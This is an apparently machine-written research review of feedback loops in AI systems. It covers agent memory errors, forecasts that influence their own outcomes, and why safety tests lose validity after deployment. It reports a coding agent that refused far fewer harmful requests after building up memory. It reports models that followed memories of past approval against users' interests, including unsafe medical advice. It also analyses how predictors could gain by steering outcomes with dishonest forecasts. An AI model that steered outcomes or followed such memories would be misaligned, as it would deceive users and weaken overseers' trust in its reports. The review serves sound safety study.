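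Deleting records also helped when results were judged accurately. Xiong and colleagues removed records that the agent had retrieved several times with poor results. When they judged results against the correct answers, accuracy rose from 38.9% to 42.7% on hospital records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. When the AI judge rated the results instead, accuracy on network attacks fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, because the judge sometimes removed useful records. A policy that also deleted rarely used records reached 42.9% on hospital records with only 248 stored records, compared with 1,012 when nothing was deleted.

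The best results in these experiments depend on an answer key, which a deployed agent would not have. As with filters for synthetic training data, the improvement comes from information the agent did not produce.

### Lessons that return after deletion

Many agents store lessons as well as records. A record lists what the agent did and whether it succeeded, while a lesson is a rule or summary that a model infers from records. A wrong lesson can come back after someone deletes it. Suppose an agent has stored the lesson "look for the microwave in the cupboards". On its next cooking task it opens every cupboard, then notices the microwave on the counter and completes the task. If someone then deletes the lesson, the record of the task still shows a success that began with opening cupboards, and a model that summarises this record may infer the same lesson again.

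*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this *error reproduction*. It proposes *anti-persistence*, in which the agent keeps its records but writes new lessons for each task and discards them afterwards. The agent also uses its past results to decide what kind of lesson to write, or whether to use the records directly. Old mistakes can still return through the records.

Wang and colleagues compared memory designs over ten rounds. In each round the agent attempted 50 practice tasks and updated its memory. The researchers then froze the memory and tested the agent on a separate set of tasks. They used three benchmarks, ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world), WebShop (online shopping) and ScienceWorld (school science), and three models, Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B, giving nine combinations of benchmark and model. The table shows success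 rates after the last round.

| Memory design | Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld | Average of all nine combinations |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 29.3% | 40.6% |
| Records only | 41.6% | 53.5% |
| Lessons only | 42.7% | 49.0% |
| Records and lessons (joint memory) | 33.3% | 49.3% |
| Records kept, lessons discarded after use | 54.7% | 59.9% |

Memory helped more than the paper's title suggests. The three designs in the middle of the table beat having no memory in 26 of 27 comparisons. The exception was joint memory with Llama-4-Scout on ScienceWorld, which scored 7.2%, against 9.4% without memory. But some designs helped much less than others. With Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld, joint memory raised the success rate by 4 percentage points, while discarding the lessons raised it by 25.

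Anti-persistence differs from the other designs in more than what it discards, so a narrower comparison is more informative. Wang and colleagues changed only whether their own system stored its lessons. Storing them cut Llama-4-Scout's success rate on ALFWorld from 54.7% to 26.7%, slightly below its result with no memory. Qwen3-Coder-Next's rate fell only from 96.0% to 92.7%. On WebShop, the losses were 12.3 points for Llama-4-Scout and 6.7 for Qwen3-Coder-Next.

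These results show that stored lessons did harm, but not that error reproduction was the cause, because an agent can also reuse a bad lesson directly. The evidence for reproduction comes from an audit of how lessons descended from one another. Wang and colleagues flagged a lesson if the agent's success rate was at least 5 points lower on tasks where it retrieved the lesson than on other tasks. In most of the six settings, lessons with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, and the largest gap was 55 points. However, a sound lesson about difficult tasks would also be flagged, and so would its descendants if the agent retrieved them for the same tasks. The researchers accept that the audit cannot establish a cause.

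A smaller test measured the immediate effect of wrong lessons. Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded on 40% of 30 tasks with correct lessons, 23% with no lessons and 20% with wrong ones. Compared with having no lessons, it completed about five more tasks with correct lessons and only about one fewer with wrong ones.

Checking lessons before storing them had mixed results. When a stronger model, GPT-5.5, screened each new lesson on WebShop, the success rate with a memory of lessons rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when the researchers added the approved lessons to anti-persistence, its success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. Even a lesson that is true in general can distract an agent that could have written a more suitable one for the task.

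### A memory that only grows

In an *append-only* memory, the agent adds records and never changes or deletes any. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, use a simple model to ask whether the errors in such a memory grow or fade. The memory has n records about one question, and a share f of them is false. At each step the agent retrieves k records at random, answers the question and stores its answer. If the answer is false with probability g, the expected false share becomes

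(nf + g)/(n + 1)

which is a change of (g − f)/(n + 1). On average, the false share therefore rises when g is greater than f and falls when g is less than f.

The value of g depends on how readily the model copies errors. Chen and colleagues measure this with a *copy function*, which gives the probability of a false answer for each possible number of false records among the k retrieved. When false records are rare, the agent hardly ever retrieves more than one at a time, and the chance of retrieving one is about kf. Let c be the probability that the model copies one false record when the other k − 1 are true. Then g is about kf × c, which exceeds f if c exceeds 1/k.

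With k = 8, this threshold is 12.5%. Suppose 1% of the records are false. The agent then retrieves at least one false record about 7.7% of the time. If the model copies it with probability 20%, about 1.5% of new answers are false and the false share grows. If the probability is 10%, about 0.8% are false and the share shrinks. Retrieving more records lowers the threshold because each false record gets more chances to be copied.

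The derivation of the 1/k threshold assumes that the agent stores one answer per step, removes nothing, retrieves at random, and answers correctly when it retrieves no false record. The threshold correctly predicted whether the share of false records would rise or fall in 353 of 360 runs about the capitals of real places.

### Why runs end near an extreme

Chen and colleagues' main experiment used invented companies so the models could not already know the answers. The memory started with ten records of a figure such as a company's revenue. Nine contained the same false value, which differed from the true one by a single digit. Five models each did 44 runs of 150 steps and retrieved eight records per step.

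Of the 220 runs, 173 ended with more than about 51% of the records in memory false, 39 ended with less than about 31% false, and only 8 ended in between. The false share can reach 159 out of 160, or 99.4%, but not 100%, because the one true record from the start always stays in memory. In an earlier set of 15 runs, seven ended with a mostly false memory, and six of those memories were more than 93% false.

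Runs move towards an extreme because copying reinforces itself. When the memory holds more false records, more of the eight retrieved records are false, which makes another false answer more likely. Chen and colleagues checked this by replacing the model with a biased coin that ignored the records and gave a false answer 30% of the time. With the coin, 113 of 300 runs ended with a false share between 35% and 50%, compared with 7 of 220 runs with the real models.

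Chance in the first few steps can decide the outcome. In each of two runs with Gemma 3 27B, about different companies, seven of the first eight records retrieved were false. In one run, the model answered with the true value anyway. It went on to write the true value 148 times out of 150, and the false share of the memory fell to 7%. In the other run, its first answer and all later ones were false, which left the memory 99.4% false.

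Early answers have more effect because the memory is still small. The eleventh record can change the false share by up to 9 percentage points, and the 160th by less than one. But memory size is only part of the explanation. Chen and colleagues calculate that a run could in principle still reach either extreme until step 49, yet the direction after only two steps predicted the outcome in 12 of the 15 earlier runs. They have not found out why runs settle on a direction so early.

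The average change is also a poor guide to single runs. When 90% of the records in memory were false at the start, four of the five models had less than a 90% chance of giving a false answer, so the formula predicts that the false share will fall. But every model ended with a mostly false memory in at least 68% of its runs. This also happened with larger models, and in all 20 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A memory that starts out mostly true can also become mostly false. In a test of one model, this happened in half of the runs that began with one false record in ten.

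The true records remain in the memory even when the agent rarely uses them. With Gemma 3 27B and a memory that was 90% false, a single attempt gave the right answer 19% of the time, but at least one of eight attempts did so 63% of the time. A fall in an agent's accuracy therefore does not show that its memory has lost the information. A memory that deletes or overwrites records, however, could lose the true ones completely.

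### Early corrections and majority checks

Corrections to an append-only memory work best when made early. Chen and colleagues inserted 15 true records into runs whose memory started 90% false, varying only the timing. Without these records, 47% of runs ended with a mostly false memory, compared with 40% when the true records came last, 33% when they were spread evenly and 20% when they came first. Timing mattered more with 45 true records. The figure was then 7% when they came first and 47% when they came last, the same as with none.

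Adding true records to an agent's memory helps more when it is done early, largely because the memory is still small. If the memory holds ten records, nine of them false, adding 15 true ones cuts the false share from 90% to 36%. The agent will then retrieve mostly true records and is likely to add more true ones. If the same 15 are added at the end, when up to 144 of 145 records are false, the false share may fall only to 90%, and the agent has already given its wrong answers.

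A consistency check that let a new answer into the memory only if it agreed with the majority made matters worse when the memory started mostly false. It admitted the false answers and rejected the corrections, and all five models ended with a memory that was about 99% false. When the memory started mostly true, the check was helpful or harmless. A consistency check has no outside information about which answer is true, so it can only strengthen whichever answer is already ahead.

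Labelling the source of each record made no difference unless the labels were related to whether the records were true. An agent's own answers were about as reliable as the records it had read, so knowing that an answer was its own did little to help the agent judge whether it was true. Showing the model its previous answer alongside the retrieved records seemed to help when most records in memory were true at the start, but made no clear difference when most were false.

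All these results depend on the retrieval rule. Most agents rank records by their similarity to the question instead of retrieving them at random. When Chen and colleagues ranked records this way, the same eight came back at almost every step. The share of runs that ended mostly false fell from 53% to 3% for memories that started 10% false, and rose from 93% to 100% for memories that started 90% false. Ranking removed most of the chance from retrieval, so each memory moved further toward its initial majority. Because the question does not contain the true value, no ranking by similarity to the question can favour the true records.

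The researchers also planted the first errors themselves, so the experiments do not show how often errors first enter a deployed agent's memory. Invented companies are also a hard case, because the model has no knowledge that contradicts a false record. When every retrieved record was false, the models repeated the falsehood every time for invented companies. For real capitals, they repeated it 71% of the time for the places least familiar to them and 41% for the most familiar.

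### Safe behaviour after many tasks

Memory can change an agent's behaviour even when every record in it is accurate. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) built a coding agent on Qwen3-Coder-480B and had it work on ordinary software problems for three rounds, summarising useful strategies as it went. Before it had any memory, the agent refused 99.4% of requests to write harmful code. With the strategies in its context, it refused 54.4%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The other 25% of requests ended in neither outcome.

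Nobody had put anything harmful into this memory. A collection of strategies for completing coding tasks may make the agent more inclined to complete the next one rather than refuse it, much as a history of wrong answers makes another wrong answer likely. But the experiment compared the strategies with no memory, so some of the change could come from having a longer context, whatever it contained. The experiment also measured refusals only once before and once after, so it cannot show whether they declined gradually or suddenly.

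Shao and colleagues found another problem in agents that remember how people reacted to them. Suppose a customer-service agent has records of refunds earning good ratings. The agent may start to offer refunds to customers who did not ask for one, and the good ratings that follow add to the records in favour of refunds. This resembles the GPT-4o update that rewarded the model for users' approval, except that here the ratings change the agent's memory and not its weights.

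To measure this, the researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a set of past experiences and a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, followed what had succeeded in the past, against the interests of the user or the business. GPT-5 did so least often and Gemini 2.5 Pro most often. In one medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro told a user who had been shot to stay calm and breathe deeply. Because the researchers wrote these memories by hand, the figure measures how models respond to a misleading memory, not how often agents form one. However, Shao and colleagues report similar results when the memories came from simulated conversations with users.

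Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* that safety reminders gave agents only superficial protection against this kind of drift. They also monitored agents on Moltbook, a social network where AI agents read and absorb each other's posts, and found that this interaction may not make agents less safe. An agent may therefore be able to take in a lot of machine-written text without becoming less cautious.

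## Does a loop give a system a reason to steer its own inputs?

An agent that stores a false record changes its own later inputs, but nothing in the memory experiments rewarded it for doing so. A recommender can also change its later inputs, by making people click more. If training rewards clicks, it can reinforce this behavior.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when training leads a learner to exploit a feedback loop. *Auto-induced distributional shift* means a change in a learner's inputs caused by its own outputs. For example, a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score either by predicting better or by driving away users who are hard to predict. Such shifts can also be good, as when a collision alarm changes its own data because drivers brake and avoid the crashes it predicted.

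An incentive is *present* if some behaviour would improve the learner's performance. It is *revealed* to the learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up that behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. For example, a model could always score better by memorising its test data, but developers hide this incentive by keeping the test data out of training. The learner *pursues* an incentive if it adopts the behaviour. A revealed incentive can go unpursued, perhaps because the behaviour is too hard to learn. A path in a causal influence diagram shows only that an incentive may be present.

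### Short-sighted learners under selection

Krueger and colleagues built two tests simple enough that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts a value above 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero on the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 therefore adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now, but lets the learner predict the first number without error on the next step.

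The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. The table shows its reward in each round.

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the reward by 0.5 in the current round but lowers it by 1 in the next. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 per round, while one that always defects averages −0.5. The learner in this test is *myopic*, meaning its training counts only the current reward, so it should learn to defect. If it cooperates, something has revealed the incentive to influence its own future.

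Ordinary learners passed both tests almost every time. They often failed when Krueger and colleagues added *population-based training*, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate.

Suppose ten learners play several rounds between selections. Two always cooperate and eight always defect. In the last round before selection, the cooperators earn 0 and the defectors −0.5, so the method copies the cooperators. If nothing else changed, there would be four cooperators after the first selection, then six, eight and ten. Each learner's own training still pushes it towards defection, but selection favours cooperation. Failures were more common in larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusual cooperator, and with shorter intervals between selections,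 which let selection act more often.

Selection revealed the incentive even when it used rewards from only one round. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so its current reward tends to be higher. The same correlation can mislead a myopic learner even without an outer process. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. If previous moves were unrelated to current ones, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating would earn −0.5. But a Q-learner tends to repeat its previous move, so it mostly defects after defecting and cooperates after cooperating, which makes its reward estimates for the two actions about equal. In three of five runs, the Q-learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

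Krueger and colleagues propose *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. The benefit of cooperating then goes to the next learner in that copy, so selection no longer favours learners that cooperate. Context swapping brought failures in both tests down to near the level of ordinary learners, although in one setting, with ten learners and selection after every round, the swapped learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

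In a simulated news recommender, a shift in the audience was not enough to show that the recommender was exploiting an incentive to steer its inputs. Showing an article always raised a user's interest in similar ones, and users who disliked what they saw visited less, so the audience shifted under any recommender. Finding evidence of an exploited incentive required comparing training methods. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster than with ordinary training, the audience and its interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. This extra shift appeared only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%; below that, population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training.

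### Selection between generations of language models

No study appears to have repeated these tests on language models. Ordinary pretraining should hide the incentive, because the training text stays the same whatever the model predicts. *Scheming AIs* (2023) points out that this training rewards computations that help a model predict later words, not just the next one. But it doesn't reward the model for changing those words.

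The closest evidence concerns selection between generations. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) simulated users sharing a model's good answers online and developers training the next model on them. They gave Qwen3 4B, a small language model, 1,000 planning puzzles in each of three domains. A program discarded the wrong solutions, and each new generation trained on the correct ones from all earlier generations, using only the shortest plan for each puzzle. After five generations, the models solved about three times as many puzzles as the original in two domains and five times as many in the third. The models were tested on the same puzzles they had practised on, though later generations also found much longer plans.

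Corrêa and colleagues prove that training only on accepted answers moves the weights in the same direction as reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. Whoever decides which answers to keep therefore sets a reward, perhaps without knowing it, and this reward could work against the model's safety training. The experiment did not test steering, because no answer could make the checking program more lenient. If users judge the answers instead, an answer that changed what they accept could make later answers more likely to pass.

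A loop can also arise when a model predicts itself. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) trained language models to predict their own behaviour better, using records of that behaviour. The training improved some narrow predictions but also changed the behaviour they were predicting. This shows that the loop exists. To show that a model exploits it, we would need to see the model's behaviour become easier to predict because training had rewarded predictability.

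### Forecasts scored on outcomes they affect

The question is most pressing for predictors, because developers may use them believing that a system that only makes forecasts has no goals of its own. A *scoring rule* turns a forecast and an outcome into a score. It is *proper* if forecasters maximise their expected score by reporting what they believe, and *strictly proper* if any other report lowers their expected score. Squared error, with its sign reversed so that higher is better, is strictly proper. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also strictly proper, and language models maximise it in pretraining.

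These guarantees assume that the forecast does not affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues drop the assumption in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023). They let f(p) be what a forecaster believes about the outcome after publishing forecast p, so an honest forecast is a fixed point, where f(p) = p.

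They prove that no strictly proper scoring rule always rewards honesty. For any such rule and any fixed point that gives every outcome a nonzero probability, the world could respond in a way that makes another forecast score higher, even if the response is damping and there is only one fixed point. They also show that if the response is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best forecast is almost never a fixed point, unless it gives some outcome zero probability.

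Near a fixed point, a misstatement of size h lowers the score by an amount proportional to h², because the honest report is already the best one for that outcome distribution. But the misstatement also shifts the outcome distribution by an amount proportional to h, and if this makes the outcome more predictable, the score rises in proportion. For small enough h, the gain is larger than the loss. The exaggerated forecasts of the biased coin are one example.

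With several fixed points, the score can also favour one future over another. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts the chance p of a run on a bank, with readers withdrawing money in response. The actual chance of a run is then

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

which equals p at 10%, 60% and 90%. The table shows the expected squared error of these and two other forecasts.

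| Forecast | Actual chance of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The forecasts of 10% and 90% are equally honest and have the same error, so the score gives the system no reason to prefer that the bank survives. Announcing that a run is certain produces the lowest error.

### How large the error can be

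For squared error and a yes-or-no outcome, Oesterheld and colleagues' bound comes to

|forecast − actual chance| ≤ L · |forecast − 1/2|

where the forecast is the one with the best expected score, and L is the most that the actual chance can move for each point the forecast moves. In the original coin example, L was 0.2 and the optimal forecast was 83.3%, so the bound is 6.7 percentage points, exactly the size of the error. If L is below 1, the distance from the forecast to the honest fixed point is at most L/(1 − L) times the distance from the forecast to one half. This second bound grows without limit as L approaches 1.

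In 948 simulated random worlds with five possible outcomes and a linear response, the best-scoring forecast was an average distance of 0.10 from the actual probabilities, about the same as wrongly moving 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. Real responses to forecasts may look nothing like these random ones.

With two outcomes, a different strictly proper scoring rule can make the error as small as one likes, but such rules penalize mistakes far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. Suppose L is 1 and the error must stay within one percentage point. The exponential rule that Oesterheld and colleagues construct then penalizes a small mistake near two-thirds about 4,000 times as heavily as the same mistake near one-half. They prove that every rule with such a guarantee has a similar imbalance, so an AI trained on one might forecast badly at probabilities where the penalties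 are small. With three or more outcomes, no strictly proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response of a given strength.

### Would a trained predictor steer?

These theorems describe which forecasts score best, so they show that an incentive to steer exists, but not whether a trained model will act on it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways this could happen. A model might search over possible forecasts and choose the one with the best expected score. Population-based training or economic competition might select for steering. Developers might build the model by some method other than gradient descent. Or a model trained only on historical data might start to steer once its forecasts can affect outcomes.

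The last route is the hardest to assess, because historical data can't be used to distinguish a predictor that ignores its influence from one that would use it. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* makes the general point that several policies can fit the training data equally well and behave differently afterwards. But that alone is a weak reason to expect steering. A commenter on *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* replies that a model that predicts well in training and then outputs only error messages would also fit the data perfectly. Someone who expects steering has to explain why training would produce a predictor that steers rather than any of the others that fit.

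### Scoring that removes the gain

One alternative is repeated retraining, which Oesterheld and colleagues show can lead to honest forecasts, as can no-regret learning and prediction markets in which each trader is small. But the fixed point that the process reaches depends on where it starts. In the bank example, retraining from a forecast of 50% ends at a 10% chance of a run, and retraining from 70% ends at 90%.

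Another approach is to ask for a separate forecast for each action that people might take in response. This removes the original influence but creates a new one, because the forecasts now affect which action people choose. Hudson uses an example from Othman and Sandholm, which can be illustrated with two products. Product A has a 50% chance of success and product B has a 25% chance, and the company launches whichever has the better forecast. An honest predictor has an expected logarithmic score of −0.69. If it claims that A has a 20% chance, the company launches B, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expected score rises to −0.56.

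Hudson uses two or more predictors and subtracts from each one's score the average score of the others. Suppose an honest predictor gives A a 50% chance, a dishonest one says 20%, and the company believes the more favourable forecast for each product. The company launches A, and the honest predictor finishes 0.22 ahead. If both had lied in the same way, each would have scored 0, so either could gain by telling the truth. Making the outcome more predictable no longer helps a predictor, because it raises the others' scores too. The main theorem assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities. In a toy environment, training with this scoring method could also remove manipulation that a model had already learned.

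### Training that ignores consequences

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) focuses instead on the training process. It proposes a predictor that estimates how likely a statement is to be true, given a fixed dataset and a prior (a set of starting probabilities). The dataset separates claims from facts. For example, a blog post saying that a bank is failing becomes a record that someone wrote this, and the predictor must separately estimate whether the bank is failing. This design is meant to let the predictor explain human writing without adopting the writers' goals.

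*Consequence-invariant training* never rewards or selects a predictor for the effects of deploying its answers. LawZero, the organisation behind the design, says that the predictor has no incentive to influence what happens next. The rule excludes reinforcement learning from users' reactions, as in Cursor's training of Composer, and releasing several versions to keep the one whose forecasts turn out best. Training may still include questions about the future and penalise an answer that the data do not support, but not because of what publishing the answer would cause.

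Bengio and colleagues also state the rule as a symmetry. If two possible futures are equally likely under the prior and share the same past, swapping them should make no difference to training. For example, a number might move up or down by one at each step, with odds that depend partly on the published forecast. If up and down are mirror images, a predictor with this symmetry cannot push the number towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to push equally towards −5. But it could push the number towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. The symmetry also gives no protection where the prior already favours one future.

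The design treats a published forecast as an intervention. If a predictor were given a newspaper's forecast of a 90% chance of a bank run, it might assign a higher probability to the bank already being in trouble. But when it predicts the effects of the system itself publishing 90%, it must keep its estimates about the bank's past fixed and change only its estimates about later events. It can therefore predict that publishing the forecast would frighten depositors.

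When several forecasts are fixed points, as 10%, 60% and 90% are in the bank example, the *scaffold*, not the predictor, chooses among them. The scaffold is the ordinary code around the predictor, and it must follow explicit criteria that people can audit. For example, it could publish the 10% forecast because that one carries the lowest risk of harm. If no forecast is a fixed point, the scaffold can publish the one that comes closest, and it can withhold any forecast that would raise the risk of a specified harm too much. The system as a whole can therefore still steer events, but code that people can read makes the decision, and whoever wrote the criteria is responsible for it.

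Bengio and colleagues then bound the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that, if deployed, would raise the risk of the specified harm above a set limit even with these safeguards. They take the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training loss, and multiply it by the largest factor by which training can increase this share. If the share were one in a billion and training multiplied it by 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

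Nobody can compute either number in practice. Bengio and colleagues argue that the share is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, 10,000 wrong safety judgments each occur in 1% of predictors, so if the errors were independent, one predictor in 10^20,000 would make all of them. The theorem does not assume independence, and errors in a real network can have a common cause, such as one false belief about what harms people. The second number should be small because no training signal favours dangerous predictors, but the rule alone does not guarantee this. The paper also does not cover harm from honest mistakes or deliberate misuse.

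### Consequences in the next dataset

The rule allows a forecast's consequences to become training data for a later predictor. Suppose a predictor's forecast contributes to a bank run. The run cannot change that predictor, whose dataset is fixed, but developers may record the run in a larger dataset and train a second predictor on it. The first predictor's forecast can then affect the second's estimate of how often banks fail, and therefore its forecasts. If the second predictor underestimates how much the first forecast contributed to the run, it could overestimate the risk at other banks, and its forecasts could frighten their depositors too.

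Bengio and colleagues hold that this creates no reward for steering. The first predictor's training ended before the run, so the run cannot improve that predictor's score. The second predictor's score depends on how well it explains the records, whatever caused them, not on whether its own forecasts come true. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, an incentive may be present across generations but hidden within each training run.

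This argument works if only data pass from one generation to the next. But if developers also choose which predictors to copy or develop further by how well their forecasts turned out, they are doing population-based training by hand. Bengio and colleagues also forbid letting deployment outcomes shape the selection of future predictors. A developer who follows this rule strictly must ignore a predictor's real-world track record when choosing its successor, even though customers are most likely to ask for that evidence.

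The rule also does not apply to the customers. Suppose two companies sell forecasts about many banks like the one in the table, and each bank's depositors read only one company's forecasts. One company honestly forecasts a 10% chance of a run every time, and the other always announces that a run is certain. The second company causes far more runs, but its average squared error is lower, at 0.054 against 0.090. Customers who compare only squared error will choose it, and its methods will spread even if neither company trained on the results. Profit can also favour steering. Fybish and Susnjak note that firms with enough influence over outcomes can use predictions to move people towards more profitable outcomes.

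The strength of such selection among real forecasters is unknown. Selection should be weak where forecasts barely affect outcomes, because steering then does little to improve a company's record.

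## Which safety tests stop being valid once a loop closes?

A forecasting company's good record may reflect skill, or it may only mean that its forecasts made events easier to predict. Other common kinds of safety evidence also depend on assumptions that a feedback loop can break.

### Loss measured before deployment

Developers usually test a new model on data that already exist, and those data come from a world in which an older model was in use. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, work out how far the new model's loss after deployment can differ from its loss in the test. Suppose that moving a data point by one unit changes the new model's loss by at most L, and that the data have sensitivity ε, as in the convergence theorem for retraining. Then

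|loss after deployment − loss in the test| ≤ L · ε · (distance between the old and new models)

The proof has two steps. First, by the sensitivity bound, the earth mover's distance between the old and new data is at most ε times the distance between the models. Second, moving a share m of the probability by a distance r changes the average loss by at most L·m·r. The earth mover's distance is the smallest total of m·r over all ways of turning the old distribution into the new one, so the average loss changes by at most L times that distance.

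With L = 2, ε = 0.3 and models 0.5 apart, the data move by at most 0.15 and the loss changes by at most 0.3. A model with a loss of 0.4 in the test could therefore have a loss anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7 in use.

In the original coin example, the test result is off by exactly as much as the bound allows. On tosses from before deployment, the model that predicts 0.7 and 0.3 has an expected squared error of 0.21. Changing one toss from heads to tails changes its squared error by 0.4, so L = 0.4. The sensitivity is 0.2 and the model is 0.2 away from the starting point, which gives a bound of 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.016. After deployment the expected squared error is 0.194, which is 0.016 lower than in the test. The bound limits the size of this difference but not its direction.

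Each deployment gives developers a new point to measure from. If they first deploy a model halfway between the current model and the new one, then test the new one on the resulting data, the remaining distance is 0.25 and the bound falls to 0.15. A trial with few users helps less. Jagadeesan and colleagues note that for a traffic app, ε is roughly proportional to the number of users. A trial on 1% of drivers would have about a hundredth of the full sensitivity, and could miss a traffic jam that appears when everyone follows the same advice.

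The bound also assumes that people have finished reacting to the new model. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that traffic may settle within hours, while loan applicants may take years to learn how a new model works. They know of no study that has built a distribution map by deploying a series of real models and recording the data each one produced. Developers therefore usually have to estimate ε from partial evidence, such as the jump in graduation rates at a school's cutoff.

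A pre-deployment test remains valid if what it measures does not respond to the model, such as whether a program adds numbers correctly. It is also a good guide if the response is weak and gradual and the new model is similar to one already in use.

### Cutoffs and crowded scores

When people act when a prediction crosses a cutoff, ε may have no finite value, and the bound then no longer holds. In the extreme school, for example, a new model that moves the prediction from just below the cutoff to just above it has a failure rate of 0% in the existing records but 100% once the school deploys it.

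Spreading out people's scores can restore a bound on the effect of moving a decision cutoff. In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) consider a bank that lends to applicants who score above a cutoff, where receiving the loan changes the chance of default by λ. Let B be the highest density of applicants at any score. Moving the cutoff by r then changes the decision for at most a share Br of applicants, and changes the probability of any event by at most λBr. If λ = 0.1, B = 2 and r = 0.05, at most 10% of applicants get a different decision and no event's probability changes by more than 1 percentage point.

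This limits the damage done to *conformal prediction*, a method that gives each case a set of possible outcomes and guarantees that the set contains the true one with a chosen probability. A 90% guarantee before the change becomes an 89% guarantee after it. If all the applicants had the same score, like the patients with fast-growing tumours, B would be infinite and the bound would be useless.

Mahrous and Di Pietro also study guarantees that must hold at a stable point of retraining. These guarantees require about 4 times as much data when the sensitivity, here λB, is 0.5, and about 100 times as much when it is 0.9. At 1 or above, no method can give a useful guarantee that covers every possible loop of that strength, though a particular loop may still be harmless.

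People may react to a cutoff more smoothly than simple theories predict. If borrowers always adjusted their finances just enough to qualify, there would be a gap in credit scores just below the lender's cutoff. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) notes that real credit scores do not fit this pattern. Even if scores are distributed smoothly, the lender's decision changes abruptly at the cutoff, and the outcomes for people near it can too.

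### Tests of a model that has since changed

A test result applies to the system tested. Cursor can release a new version of Composer every five hours, so a two-week audit could finish 67 versions after it started. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) describes two ways a model provider can make an audit out of date. In *version drift*, the provider keeps the model but changes something around it, such as the safety filters or default settings. In *product drift*, it puts a different model behind the same name or withdraws the model.

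Benchmark scores can change a lot between releases of a model. *The Moving Target* (2026) measured these changes over eight transitions in four lines of open chat models. The changes had a standard deviation of 12.9 percentage points on fairness benchmarks and 7.5 on safety benchmarks. Fairness and safety scores tended to rise, while truthfulness scores tended to fall. Eight transitions are too few to establish a general trend, and a feedback loop may not have caused the changes, but their size is a good reason to test each release again.

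An agent with memory can change its behavior without a new release, like the coding agent that refused far fewer harmful requests after a period of ordinary work. A test with an empty memory remains valid for an agent that starts every task that way. Tests of any other agent should include the kind of memory it will have when deployed.

### Comparison with the previous version

Many approval rules require only that a new version be about as good as the last one. If a rule lets a risk rise by 1% with each release, the risk can reach 1.01¹⁰⁰, or 2.7 times, its original level after 100 releases, even though every release passed. If each change were equally likely to be a 1% rise or a 1% fall, most of them would cancel and the risk would typically end within about 10% of where it began. A loop can prevent this cancelling by pushing in the same direction every time, as when a reward keeps selecting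 the same habit.

In drug trials, researchers call this kind of gradual decline *bio-creep*. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it for a diagnostic program in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They measured the program's accuracy by its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it flags, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update was acceptable if it improved one measure and lowered the other by no more than 0.05.

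Feng and colleagues simulated a series of updates in which each proposed version was 0.025 worse than the last approved one on one measure and 0.0125 better on the other, with the two measures taking turns getting worse. Every two approved updates therefore lowered each measure by 0.0125, and 16 would lower each by 0.1. When they tested each version only against the last approved one, both measures ended up significantly worse than at the start.

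Requiring each new version to be acceptable compared with every earlier approved version kept the decline across versions under control. Comparing only with the first version worked less well. In a simulation where the models first improved and then alternately got worse and better, a later version could lose much of the improvement and still pass that comparison.

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the error guarantees of even the stricter rules hold only if the data keep the same distribution throughout. A loop can change that distribution, and it can also affect the outcomes used for scoring. Feng and colleagues give the example of a blood test for cancer risk. Its results may change what patients and doctors do so much that nobody can measure the outcome the test was meant to predict.

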